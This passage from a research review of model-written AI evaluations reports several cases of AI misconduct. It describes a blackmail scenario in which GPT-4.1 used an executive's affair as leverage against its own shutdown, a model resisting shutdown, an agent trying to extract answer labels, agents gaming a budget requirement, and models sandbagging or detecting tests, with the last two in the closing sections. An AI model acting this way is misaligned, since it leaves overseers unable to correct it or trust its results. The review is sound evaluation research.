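Lu and colleagues highlight a spatial reasoning task as one of their successes. The task describes three views of a solid and asks for its shape. The front view is a square, 4 units on each side, with a triangle 3 units high on top. The side view is a rectangle with a triangle on top, 4 units wide and 5 units tall in total. The top view is a square. GPT-4o answered that the solid was a square pyramid, and ACD scored this as correct. But a pyramid's side view has no rectangle, so a block with a pyramid on top would be a better answer. The views also contradict each other, because the front view makes the solid 7 units tall and the side view makes it 5.

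Lu and colleagues also highlight GPT-4o's success on a variant of "Einstein's riddle", a logic puzzle about the residents of five houses. They call the variant new and say it has 17 clues, but the version in their appendix has 15, which closely match those of the classic puzzle. GPT-4o may have memorized the answer.

A more clear-cut failure came when GPT-4o was asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. It answered 10 instead of 12. Another recorded failure is doubtful. GPT-4o was asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat", and it left "Dog" in place. But the capitalisation step had already changed "dog" to "Dog", so a program that followed the steps literally would have produced exactly the same answer.

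Lu and colleagues picked these examples by hand because they found no good way to automate the choice. Crowd workers marked about 37% of tasks as surprising, too many to be useful, and the model's own picks often did not match what the researchers found surprising. ACD is therefore best at producing leads, each of which must be checked by someone who can solve the task before it counts as evidence of an ability.

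*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) reuses much of the wording of ACD's prompts in a system where the tasks and the models that solve them evolve together.

### Choosing the next test

ACD keeps proposing whatever seems new. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, try to choose the test that would be most informative. Their method, ACE, uses active learning, in which a program picks its next measurement according to what it doesn't yet know. OpenAI's o4-mini divided mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, such as Taylor series and Bayesian inference, and wrote about 109 tasks for each. The search then goes as follows:

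1. A text encoder converts the description of each capability into a list of 512 numbers, and another program reduces these to two coordinates. Related capabilities end up close together on the resulting map.
2. The solver attempts the tasks for two capabilities chosen at random.
3. A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the score and its uncertainty elsewhere on the map, much as ReElicit does for prompts.
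4. ACE picks another capability, the solver attempts its tasks, and the estimates are updated. This step repeats until the budget runs out.

In the simplest case there is one tested capability and no measurement noise. With a common choice of Gaussian process, the share of the original variance that remains at distance d from the tested point is

1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²),

where ℓ sets how quickly scores can change across the map. Suppose the solver has been tested on linear equations. If quadratic equations are half of ℓ away, 22% of the variance remains there. If solid geometry is twice ℓ away, 98% remains, so a rule that always tests the most uncertain capability would go to geometry next. Another rule picks the test that would most reduce the average uncertainty over everything still untested, which favours capabilities with many neighbours. With o3-mini as solver, both rules reduced the prediction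 error at a similar rate, but the second reduced the uncertainty faster.

This saves tests only if similar capabilities have similar scores. If a model is good at one task but bad at related ones, ACE could confidently predict a low score for that task without ever testing it. Both rules are also designed to measure the model's abilities accurately overall, not to find its greatest strengths. Afkanpour and colleagues suggest using an upper confidence bound to find what a model excels at. This rule favours capabilities whose predicted score is high or very uncertain, which seems closer to what an evaluator of dangerous capabilities needs.

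*EvalBuilder* (2026) addresses the related problem of using a varied pool of cheaper tests to predict how a model will do on an expensive agent benchmark. It describes automated benchmark development as still relatively unexplored compared with using models to write training data or harnesses.

### Letting a model study the test

A model can also investigate an existing evaluation. Prism, a tool built on Claude Code, changes one feature of a test, runs the old and new versions, compares what the solver did and decides what to try next. One agent directs the work, and three others propose the changes, run the tests and analyse the records. The agent that analyses the records isn't told which version produced them.

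In one investigation, Prism studied a well-known blackmail test, using GPT-4.1. The model plays an office assistant that learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Prism removed three instructions from the prompts, including one that encouraged the assistant to work independently. The test's main measure of blackmail fell from 78% to 26% of 50 runs, but the share of runs in which GPT-4.1 used the affair as leverage in any way fell only from 96% to 90%. GPT-4.1 had mostly stopped threatening the executive directly and begun passing the information to colleagues who could apply the pressure. The scorer missed this because it counted only emails to the executive, and only if the response contained the word "blackmail" or "leverage".

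This test measures behaviour, but a scorer can misread ability in the same way, for instance by marking a working solution wrong because its form was unexpected. An early result also misled Prism by suggesting that another change made Claude Opus 4.6 much less likely to resist being shut down. The effect disappeared when Prism repeated the experiment with more runs and a more reliable classifier.

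Petri and Bloom, two tools from Anthropic, also have models create test situations, mainly to study how a model behaves. Petri has one model hold simulated conversations with another to look for troubling behaviour. Bloom builds a set of scenarios around a behaviour the user describes. Neither is designed to find the highest score a model can reach on a task.

### The limits of the task writer

A task writer can't test for something it doesn't think of. Lu and colleagues ran ACD three times for 500 rounds with different random seeds and got roughly the same spread of tasks. They take this to mean that the method gives a stable profile of the model, but it also suggests that rerunning the same task writer is unlikely to fill the gaps. Changing the task writer added more variety. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote tasks for GPT-4o, the filter accepted 2,873 families. They covered most of the same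 subjects and added many unusual ones, such as languages for imaginary species and computing inspired by quantum biology. Many of these tasks are hard to score, so some of the added coverage came with less reliable marks. Using several task writers is still the most obvious remedy. A model that was hiding its abilities could also leave out revealing tests on purpose.

A model needs skill as well as imagination to write good tests. If it can't solve a problem, it may get the answer key wrong. It can sometimes avoid this by starting from the answer. For example, it can multiply two large prime numbers and ask the solver to recover them from the product, which is far harder than multiplying them. This works only where building a problem is easier than solving it.

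*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well different models write tests. Six models wrote questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and a panel of ten or more models answered them. The six models worked from summaries of existing benchmarks and had quotas for topic, format and difficulty, which help keep a model from writing only about the subjects it would otherwise choose most often.

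| Task writer | Faulty questions | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

*Discrimination is the correlation between answering a question correctly and doing well on the other questions.*

Models that wrote more faulty questions also tended to write questions that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones, even after Zheng and colleagues removed the faulty ones. Some of these models' tests looked hard mainly because the questions were ambiguous. The correlation between a model's skill at answering questions and its skill at writing them was only 0.37. That estimate is based on a small number of models, but it suggests that evaluators shouldn't assume the model that answers questions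 best also writes the best ones.

### Wrong answer keys

Errors in the answer key can raise or lower a score. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong and the model answers every question correctly, it scores 90%, and any further gain from searching for better prompts comes only from matching those errors. When the same model writes the key and takes the test, it may make the same mistake both times, and its wrong answer is then marked correct. The score may then no longer be a lower bound on the model's ability.

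An automatic judge can also be wrong when the answer key is right. In ACD, the judge marked two correct GPT-4o answers as failures. One gave the volume of a truncated cone as 490π/3, and the other found both solutions of a quadratic equation.

Checking the answer key before using the test helps. In ACE, o4-mini reviewed each solution it had written. Afkanpour and colleagues then solved 180 of the problems by hand and found 8 wrong solutions (4.4%). The review caught 7 of the 8, so only 1 of the 159 problems it approved had a wrong solution. But it also rejected 14 of the 172 correct solutions. Some rejections probably came from a program that couldn't read answers longer than one line. If a review rejects mostly hard problems or long answers, the test becomes easier, so evaluators should look at the rejected problems.

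These problems cover fairly standard mathematics, and the same model may be much worse at reviewing answer keys in areas it knows less well. Afkanpour and colleagues suggest using several different models and combining their verdicts using a statistical method that estimates how reliable each one is. Checking the answer with a program is better still, where that is possible.

Tests written by people need such checks too. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an agent inspect the tasks of 168 benchmarks for unclear instructions, missing software and scorers that reject valid solutions. Removing the faulty tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Expert reviewers supported the audit's findings, as did corrections that other people had submitted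 to the benchmarks. This is better evidence than the higher scores, because removing tasks that models tend to fail raises the average whether or not the tasks are faulty. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) uses a similar approach for agent benchmarks. It compares the instructions, test code and software environment with one another, because reading only the questions would miss some faults.

### Judges that favour their own answers

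Many tasks have no answer key, so a model has to judge the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied machine translation tests in which one model wrote the texts and scored the translations. Each model came first on its own test, even when the other models' tests agreed on a different order. Writing the texts and scoring the translations each gave the model an advantage, and doing both gave it a larger one. A model's texts tend to resemble one another in style even when the prompt asks for variety, and its translations do well on texts in that style. More varied source texts reduced the bias but did not remove it.

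Zheng and colleagues found only modest advantages for models answering questions written by their own family. A program could check the answers to most of their questions. A judge scored only about 22% of the responses, and for most families the judge was an outside model. The two studies are compatible if much of the bias comes from style and from judging. *Silencer* (2025) also reports that some models do worse than expected on model-written tests in general. To measure self-bias, an evaluator therefore has to compare a model's results on its own test with its results on other tests.

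A judge that prefers its own answer may simply be right, because its answer is better. Researchers therefore look at cases where the judge's answer was wrong or inferior. Even then, the judge may choose it out of confusion, since a model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two with a control. For each question that the judge got wrong, they find another model that also got it wrong. They then compare how often the judge prefers each wrong answer to a correct one:

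self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks the other model's wrong answer).

On a reading comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answer 35.3% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 29% of the time, so only 6.5 points were self-preference. Qwen2.5 7B chose its own wrong answers less often than other models' wrong answers on the same test. But Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points on general requests from users. Roytburg and colleagues repeated experiments from four earlier papers using this comparison, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. Self-preference seems to be real but smaller than earlier studies suggested, and it varies a lot between models.

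In self-elicitation, a judge's confusion is as much of a problem as its favouritism, because accepting wrong answers inflates the score whether or not the judge wrote them. The control helps explain why the judge accepts wrong answers, but an evaluator still has to correct the score.

It is unclear how much hiding the author's name reduces self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story requirements that they or other models had picked from a shared list, so the sets had no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had picked a set. Labelling a set "self" raised its score and labelling it "other" lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

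*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Showing the models' names reduced this effect by only about 8%. The style of a medical answer may be enough for a judge to favour its own text without seeing a name. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation, since it found that judges favoured their own output more when they recognised it as theirs. The bias persisted even when judges had to follow a detailed rubric. Hiding names takes almost no effort and is worth doing, but a judge from another model family, or a program where one can do the job, is a stronger safeguard.

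### Tests that look like tests

Several developers have warned that their recent models can often detect when they are being evaluated, which makes the results a less reliable guide to how the models behave in use. Model-written tests may be easier to detect because they tend to share a recognisable style.

In the 2024 critique of the questions from Perez and colleagues, researchers measured how different the model-written questions look from human-written ones. They converted each power-seeking question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trained a very simple classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The classifier was right 99% of the time, though the researchers found it hard to tell from a single question. After they had a newer model write questions on topics from the human-written set, the classifier's accuracy fell to 70%.

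This shows that the questions contain enough information to identify their source. It doesn't show that a solver uses that information, or that it would be less likely to identify a human-written question as a test. But a solver has access to at least as much detail as the classifier, and a fixed format or an unlikely scenario could also reveal that a question is a test.

The prompts for the new questions varied the setting, the length and the type of situation, and some asked for everyday scenarios. Borrowing topics from the human-written set made the new questions more like the human-written ones, but it also limited the test to subjects that people had already thought of, so the researchers left those topics out of their final version. An evaluator who wants model-written tests to resemble human-written ones faces the same trade-off, since the main reason for using a model was to go beyond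 the subjects people would choose.

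## How model-written elicitation compares with people and with other models

The comparisons so far have mostly been between one automated search and another, or between an automated search and a plain prompt. An evaluator could also ask a skilled person, or a model other than the one being tested, to write the prompts.

### How skilled people do it

Researchers at UK AISI follow a checklist for elicitation experiments, which the institute summarised in July 2025. A team had spent two months standardising these experiments across the institute because methods were often inconsistent and what worked on one model or task often failed on another.

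Under the checklist, researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, and run a small pilot study. They look for obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and keep trying prompting techniques until they run out of ones that might help. They report the ideas that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. UK AISI considers the work partly a craft, and a working group keeps revising the advice on the more intuitive parts.

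The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, builds on this protocol. It recommends dividing the test questions into three separate sets:

- An exploratory set of about two to five questions, on which evaluators read the model's answers closely and try things by hand.
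- A tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the questions, for comparing prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20 to 30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over.

A 200-question test might be split into sets of 4, 150 and 46 questions. If the model attempts each of the 46 once, its final score has a standard error of up to 7 points, so a small test can confirm only a large gain. In the guidance, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute size of each set matters more.

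This procedure is nearly the same as the automated search for a prompt. The guidance lets evaluators revise prompts by hand or with a model, as long as they record each change, the reason for it and its effect. A person may still have an advantage on the exploratory set, where evaluators read a few transcripts to notice whether something is wrong. It takes direct comparisons to tell whether that makes people better at elicitation overall.

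### Early contests over single prompts

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) introduced APE, a method that generates many instructions and tests them. APE's instructions matched or beat those written by human annotators on all 24 of the paper's language tasks. But the tasks were simple, such as giving a word's opposite, and the annotators weren't professional prompt engineers.

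*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder test, in which an experienced prompt engineer spent about 20 hours on a prompt for detecting a feeling of entrapment, a warning sign of suicide, in online posts. An automatic search with DSPy then found a prompt that did better on held-out posts. The test involved one engineer and one task, so it shows that a search can beat an expert but not that it usually does.

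### Building a whole agent

A builder can make many more kinds of mistakes when writing a harness than when writing a prompt. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build complete agents that ran on another model. Each builder got a sandbox, a service that scored its drafts on development tasks, and 12 or 24 hours. The test tasks stayed in a separate container. The underlying model was Qwen3-8B for mathematics, science questions and competitive programming, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for software repairs and terminal tasks. Each builder had three runs in each domain it attempted.

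Of the 39 pairings of a builder with a domain, only 5 beat the human baseline on average.

| Domain | Human baseline | Best model-built agent | Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 73.3 | 78.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 59.7 | 57.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Competitive programming | 55.5 | 55.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Software repairs | 63.7 | 60.9 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
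| Terminal tasks | 32.6 | 39.3 | Claude Opus 4.7 |

*Average test score in percent over three runs. Opus 4.7 attempted only software repairs and terminal tasks.*

The two wins missing from the table are Opus 4.6 in mathematics, at 74.4%, and DeepSeek-v4-Pro on terminal tasks, at 34.5%. The narrow win in competitive programming could easily be due to chance.

The human baseline varies a lot in quality. For software repairs and terminal tasks, it is Terminus-2, a harness that engineers built for this kind of work. OpenHands, another established harness, did worse than Terminus-2 in both domains, and seven pairings would have won if OpenHands had been the baseline. In the other three domains, the baseline is apparently an untuned minimal agent with ordinary prompting. There, 18 of 21 pairings did worse than the baseline, which is a more serious failure than losing to a harness built by experts.

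Much of the trouble was that the model-built agents performed inconsistently. Sonnet 4.6 built science agents that scored 56.5%, 58.5% and 0%. Kimi K2.5's mathematics agents scored 31.7%, 70.0% and 3.3%. A third of the pairings had a standard deviation above 10 points, while no human baseline had one above 5.3. Several of the zeros came from agents that didn't save partial answers, so a timeout erased all their work. The models building the agents also tended to lose track of their own deadlines.

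An evaluator can do better than the average result by running several searches, scoring the results and discarding the failures. In nine of the 39 pairings, at least one run beat the baseline's average. That count is too high, because it relies on picking the best run after seeing the test scores, and a real evaluator would have to choose using validation tasks.

The best agents were simple. In mathematics, science and programming, they ran several attempts in parallel with varied prompts, took a majority vote, used code where it helped and adjusted to the time left. None of them used a tree search or split the work between a planner and workers. For software and terminal tasks, the best designs were plain loops with a few tools and one reminder to check every requirement before finishing. Successful builders also tended to work longer and leave more time between scoring requests. The number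 of requests made little difference.

An evaluator who lets a model write the prompts also has to protect the answers from it. An auditing agent flagged five runs for cheating, including one in which GPT-5.3-Codex tried to extract the answer labels. Lu, Wang and colleagues report that the defences kept all of these attempts from raising a test score.

### Against ready-made harnesses

*HarnessOpt-Bench*, from August 2026, measures the same kind of skill but starts each search from an existing harness. Five models each ran three searches on each of four tasks in each of three coding harnesses, for 180 searches in all. Each search allowed up to 100 scoring calls on the development tasks and another 100 on the validation tasks, with a limit on how many tasks those calls could cover.

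If the starting harness scores s₀ on the held-out tasks and the final one scores s₁, the normalized gain is

g = (s₁ − s₀) / (1 − s₀).

The gain is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the search covered. A gain of 0.5 means a rise from 20% to 60%, or from 80% to 90%. The final score is s₁ = s₀ + g(1 − s₀), where s₀ is the starting score and g is the gain. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about company documents, the best gain was 0.67 from a start of 0.341, for a final score of about 0.78. Final scores can be compared with those of five ready-made harnesses that ran on the same tasks with the same solvers.

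| Task | Solver | Starting harness | Best optimized harness | Best ready-made harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | DeepSeek-V4-flash | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | DeepSeek-V4-flash | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Terminal-Bench | grok-build-0.1 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| GAIA | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

*Held-out scores. The optimized score is the best of 15 combinations of model and coding harness, each averaged over three searches.*

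The models' harnesses beat the ready-made ones on the two tasks that involve searching documents and lost on the other two. People had built the ready-made harnesses for many tasks and hadn't tuned them to these, while the models worked on one task at a time. A person given the same task and a few days might well have done better. In Xu's experiment, where the model edited the harness it was running on, three of the four models roughly matched Codex or Claude Code.

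The comparison also doesn't match token budgets, and extra attempts can account for much of a gain. In one OfficeQA search by Claude Opus 5, the last three versions mainly increased the parallel attempts at each question from three to four, then five, then six. Working in the same coding harness, Opus 5 produced OfficeQA harnesses that used an average of 1.8 million tokens per question and gained 0.67, while GPT-5.6 Sol produced ones that used 0.5 million and gained 0.49.

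### Starting from better human work

The score on GAIA was low because the starting harness was a stub that didn't work, so the models had to build an agent from nothing. *HarnessOpt-Bench* repeated the GAIA and Terminal-Bench searches from stronger starting points.

| Starting harness | Score at the start | Average after the search | Best after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA: stub | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
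| GAIA: OpenCode | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| GAIA: research agent | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Terminal-Bench: stub | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Terminal-Bench: simple shell loop | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Terminal-Bench: slow build of OpenCode | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

*Held-out scores, converted from normalized gains. The averages cover 45 searches each.*

Starting from OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, the best combination reached 0.67 on GAIA, compared with 0.51 for the best ready-made harness. On average, searches that started from better harnesses gained less but still ended with higher scores. An evaluator who wants the highest score should therefore have the model start from the best harness that people have built. The evaluator should also keep a copy of the original, because GPT-5.6 Terra made the working research agent slightly worse on average.

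On Terminal-Bench, the searches recovered only a small part of a known performance gap. They started from a version of OpenCode that connected to the solver through a generic program instead of OpenCode's own. This version ran more slowly, timed out on 45 of 111 attempts, and scored 0.38. The standard version timed out on 9 and scored 0.61. The best combination recovered about 3 of the 23 points between them. Some of the cause of the gap may have been outside the files the models could edit. Even so, an evaluator who saw only these searches would conclude that the harness was close to its limit.

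The models rarely looked for the cause of such problems in the detailed records. Only 7 of the 180 searches in the main experiment requested full records. Searches that spent more of their actions reading results tended to gain less, but a model may read more because its search is going badly. *Meta-Harness* compared results with and without access to complete records and found a large difference. *HarnessOpt-Bench* only observed what each model chose to read, so its finding doesn't necessarily conflict with that result.

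In 115 of the 162 searches with a validation score, the final harness's test score was lower than the best validation score. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores would produce this pattern, and so would a harder test set.

These results will soon be out of date. *HarnessOpt-Bench* also tested five successive releases from each of two model families, from November 2025 to July 2026, and the newest release clearly beat the oldest in every comparison. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* used builders from the older part of that range, so current models would probably win more than the 5 out of 39 it reported.

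In both benchmarks, however, one model mostly builds for a different, weaker model. The benchmarks measure a model's skill as a proposer, but don't show what happens when it has to find its own weaknesses.

### Gemma optimizes itself, then gets help

Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Building*, compared self-elicitation with outside help on the same solver. Their task was to repair security flaws in open-source software, and each round went as follows:

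1. The solver attempts 24 training flaws, twice each.
2. A program builds each patched project and checks whether the input that used to trigger the flaw still does.
3. The optimizer, which is the proposer in this system, reads the records, the check results and the developers' own fixes. It compares successful and failed attempts at the same flaw.
4. It writes two alternative plans, each with up to six edits to the harness.
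5. Both plans run on 40 separate tasks. The better one replaces the current harness only if its gain passes a statistical test and then holds up in fresh runs.

The solver never sees the developers' fixes, and a filter removes edits that name files or functions from them.

| Solver | Optimizer | Gain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | itself | 6.5 | 41.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 26.7 | 41.5 | 68.2 |
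| Gemma-4-31B | Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.2 | 45.5 | 77.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 3.8 | 60.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.2 | 59.5 | 91.8 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | itself | 0.0 | 87.5 | 87.5 |

*Percentage of 200 held-out flaws repaired. Starting scores for the same solver differ because they come from separate evaluation runs. Gains may not match exactly because of rounding.*

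An evaluator who relied on Gemma-4-31B to elicit itself would have measured a score of 48%, but the same model reached 68% with another model's help and 78% with Claude's. The 6.5-point gain could also be partly due to chance on a test of this size.

The obvious explanation is that the helpers were stronger. Muse-Glimmer-30B is about the same size as Gemma but repaired 87.5% of the flaws in the basic harness, more than twice as many as Gemma did. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a model working on itself from the effect of being a weaker optimizer. Lbath and colleagues conclude from this that the optimizer should be stronger than the solver.

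Being strong at the task did not guarantee that a model could draw out another model's ability, though. Muse-Glimmer also repaired many more flaws than GPT-OSS-120B, yet it raised that model's score by only 3.8 points. GPT-OSS kept corrupting source files when it edited several lines at once, so Claude gave it a patching tool with an interface that suited it. That and other changes raised the score by 32.2 points. An evaluator who had tried only Muse-Glimmer might have concluded that GPT-OSS had little hidden ability.

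Gemma's main weakness was getting stuck repeating a command, which helps explain why outside help was so useful. In the basic harness, it hit a limit before submitting a patch in 45% of attempts, mostly for this reason. In one case it found the right part of the code, then printed the same few lines 133 times in a row without editing anything. Claude added a guard that interrupts such loops and lets Gemma restart with a note to itself. Claude later noticed that Gemma did better when it wrote comments in its commands. Attempts with at least two blocks of comments near the start succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 43% for the rest. Claude then required Gemma to write down a hypothesis before every command, and the success rate on fresh runs of the 40 tasks rose by 32.5 percentage points.

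Finding that pattern took careful analysis of many attempts. Gemma could presumably have followed the rule at any time, but it didn't find the rule when it was the optimizer. The whole search with Claude took 85 minutes of optimizer time and about $22 in optimizer fees. At that price, an evaluator can afford to try several optimizers, including the model being evaluated, and keep the best harness.

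The gains could still partly reflect Claude's knowledge of security rather than Gemma's ability. Lbath and colleagues argue against this on the grounds that the harnesses contain general tools and procedures, not repairs. They also ran searches for the smaller Gemma-4-E4B in which Claude never saw the developers' fixes, and the score still rose from 4.0% to 20.2%. Some general expertise must still come from Claude, but that matters little to an evaluator worried about human misuse, since an attacker could also ask a stronger model for help.

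A harness also has to suit the model that uses it. The harness that Muse-Glimmer found for itself raised Gemma-4-31B's score by 24.5 points but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 12.2. Outside help should therefore include a new search for the model under test rather than reuse a harness built for another model.

### Optimizers that give up early

A proposer can also fail by stopping too soon. A June 2026 experiment measured this with tasks called inverse rubric optimization. Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a prompt that made Claude Haiku 4.5 write poems that a judge would score highly. Each of the five judges was another copy of Opus 4.6 with hidden preferences, and the proposer could learn about them only by submitting poems for scoring, up to a fixed budget.

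As the budget grew, Opus used more of it in total but a smaller share. The researchers tried several ways of making it continue:

- In the "work harder" condition, the harness saved each submission and told the agent to keep improving it. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually declared that it had reached a plateau or had nothing useful left to try. It then kept replying but stopped asking for scores. On average, more than half of the budget was left.
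- In another condition, the agent had to use 95% of its budget before the final evaluation. Agents met the requirement by scoring prompts they already had over and over in large batches.
- A handoff worked much better. When the agent submitted, the harness ended its session and started a fresh agent with the saved prompt, a summary and all the earlier results.

Regularly shortening the agent's history also worked well, which suggests that a long conversation was part of the problem. In one "work harder" run, the agent declared a prompt averaging 4.1 to be the best possible, although the researchers estimated that a score of about 9 was reachable.

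They also told the optimizer, in a short note added to its instructions, that the preferences were learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible. The note contained no advice about poems or how to search. With a budget of 1,000 scores, it raised GPT-5.5's final result from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalized scale. It also improved Opus's results without using more scores, though the agent did more thinking for each one. Adding general search advice and handoffs to the note roughly doubled Opus's performance at every budget.

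The note seems to have had a large effect for little human effort, but it relied on the researchers knowing that a high score was reachable. An evaluator testing for an unknown ability doesn't know this, and a false assurance might lead the model to waste its budget or look for ways to cheat. Still, an evaluator can run one search with the note and another without it. The experiment also covered only one kind of task, and models don't always stop early. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, 101 of 180 searches used up all the tasks they could score in development or validation.

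When a proposer reports that it has run out of ideas, an evaluator shouldn't take that as evidence that the model has reached its limit, because a new session given the same files may find something better.

### When people are the weaker guide

People can contribute only the knowledge they have. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) studied a task that models do better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model has to decide which the man wrote. Five annotators were right 60% of the time. A Llama model reached 80% after a search in which it labelled its own examples, about the same as it reached with the correct labels. The 60% is the annotators' own accuracy, not that of a model trained on their labels, but the model also did worse with their labels as examples than with its own.

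The method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of labels that fit together. It gives each possible set D the score

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label given all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling post A as more likely than post B to be by a man and also labelling B as more likely than A. The constant α sets the weight of P(D). Without I(D), the model could score well by giving every example the same label.

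The search starts with a small number of random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, which helps it avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels. The finished labels serve as examples in a prompt or as training data. Training on them goes further than searching for a prompt or harness, but the labels contain no answers from people or other models.

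Wen and colleagues also compared these labels with ones from GPT-4o, a commercial model that had already had extensive training on human feedback.

| Task | Reference labels | The model's own labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematical solutions | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
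| Identifying the male author | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

*Test accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 models. The reference labels are answer keys, except in the third row, where they come from individual human raters.*

Here the model was a better source than the outside helper on all four tasks, the opposite of what happened with Gemma. OPRO found something similar for prompts, with PaLM 2-L's own prompt beating GPT-4's by about 5 points. The tasks require different things, which may explain the contrast. To repair Gemma's harness, the optimizer had to work out why long attempts failed, and Gemma was bad at that. To label the blog posts, Llama only had to apply a distinction it had already learned, and nobody else's labels could match that distinction as closely. Random labels with the same accuracy as Llama's worked less well, which supports this explanation.

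The method fails when nothing leads the model to the distinction the evaluator wants. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as the better one, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. Its accuracy was no better than chance. The agents in the hidden-judge experiment faced a similar problem, but they could request scores and gradually learn what the judge scored highly.

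An evaluator therefore still needs an outside source of truth, even on tasks where human judgement is poor. For the blog posts, that source was the bloggers' self-reported gender. Without it, the evaluator would have had two sets of labels that were both coherent according to the model, and no way to tell that one was 80% accurate and the other no better than chance.

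## What happens if the model is holding back

Every search described so far assumes that the model is trying to do well, but a model may sandbag, or deliberately underperform. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes between a model that hides a dangerous ability on a test and one that puts less effort into safety work, such as reviewing code for security flaws. A solver sandbags by hiding an ability. A proposer, task writer or judge in a dangerous-capability evaluation is doing safety work, so it sandbags by doing that work badly. The paper points out that such work has no answer key, so a human reviewer or a weaker trusted model usually has to check it. Prompt writing has no answer key either, because nobody knows what the best possible prompt is.

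### How each role can hide an ability

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to find security flaws in 100 programs. It finds 40 with a plain prompt and would find 70 with the best possible one. If the model cooperates in every role, a good prompt search should end near 70. The table shows what happens if it holds back in just one role.

| Role that holds back | What the evaluator sees | What would expose it |
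|---|---|---|
| None | The best prompt finds 70 flaws | – |
| Solver | Every prompt finds about 40 | Better results on similar tasks that don't look dangerous |
| Proposer | The best of its prompts finds 43 | A different proposer, whose prompt finds 70 |
| Task writer | The solver finds 90 of 100 flaws, all of an easy kind | Tests from another source that include the difficult kind |
| Judge | It accepts only 40 of 70 correct answers | A program or an expert that rechecks the failed answers |

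*Invented numbers for a single test of 100 programs.*

A solver that is limiting itself to about 40 flaws will find about that many with any prompt. Five good prompts might score 38, 41, 40, 42 and 39. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the differences are noise and give the search no basis for choosing among the prompts. A better proposer or a larger budget would not help. The evaluator would report 42% and conclude that the elicitation gap is close to zero.

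To detect whether the solver is holding back, an evaluator needs to compare its performance with how it does when it has no reason to fail. *Propensities Please* (2026) includes a test that does this by giving the model a data-analysis question with and without a note. The note says that this is a dangerous-capability evaluation and that another correct answer will lead to the ability being removed. A model that does worse with the note is probably holding back. In a real evaluation, leaving out the note doesn't provide this comparison, because the model may recognise a dangerous task without it, so the evaluator needs harmless tasks of similar difficulty. According to the paper, sandbagging is hard to detect because it means performing below an ability that may be unknown.

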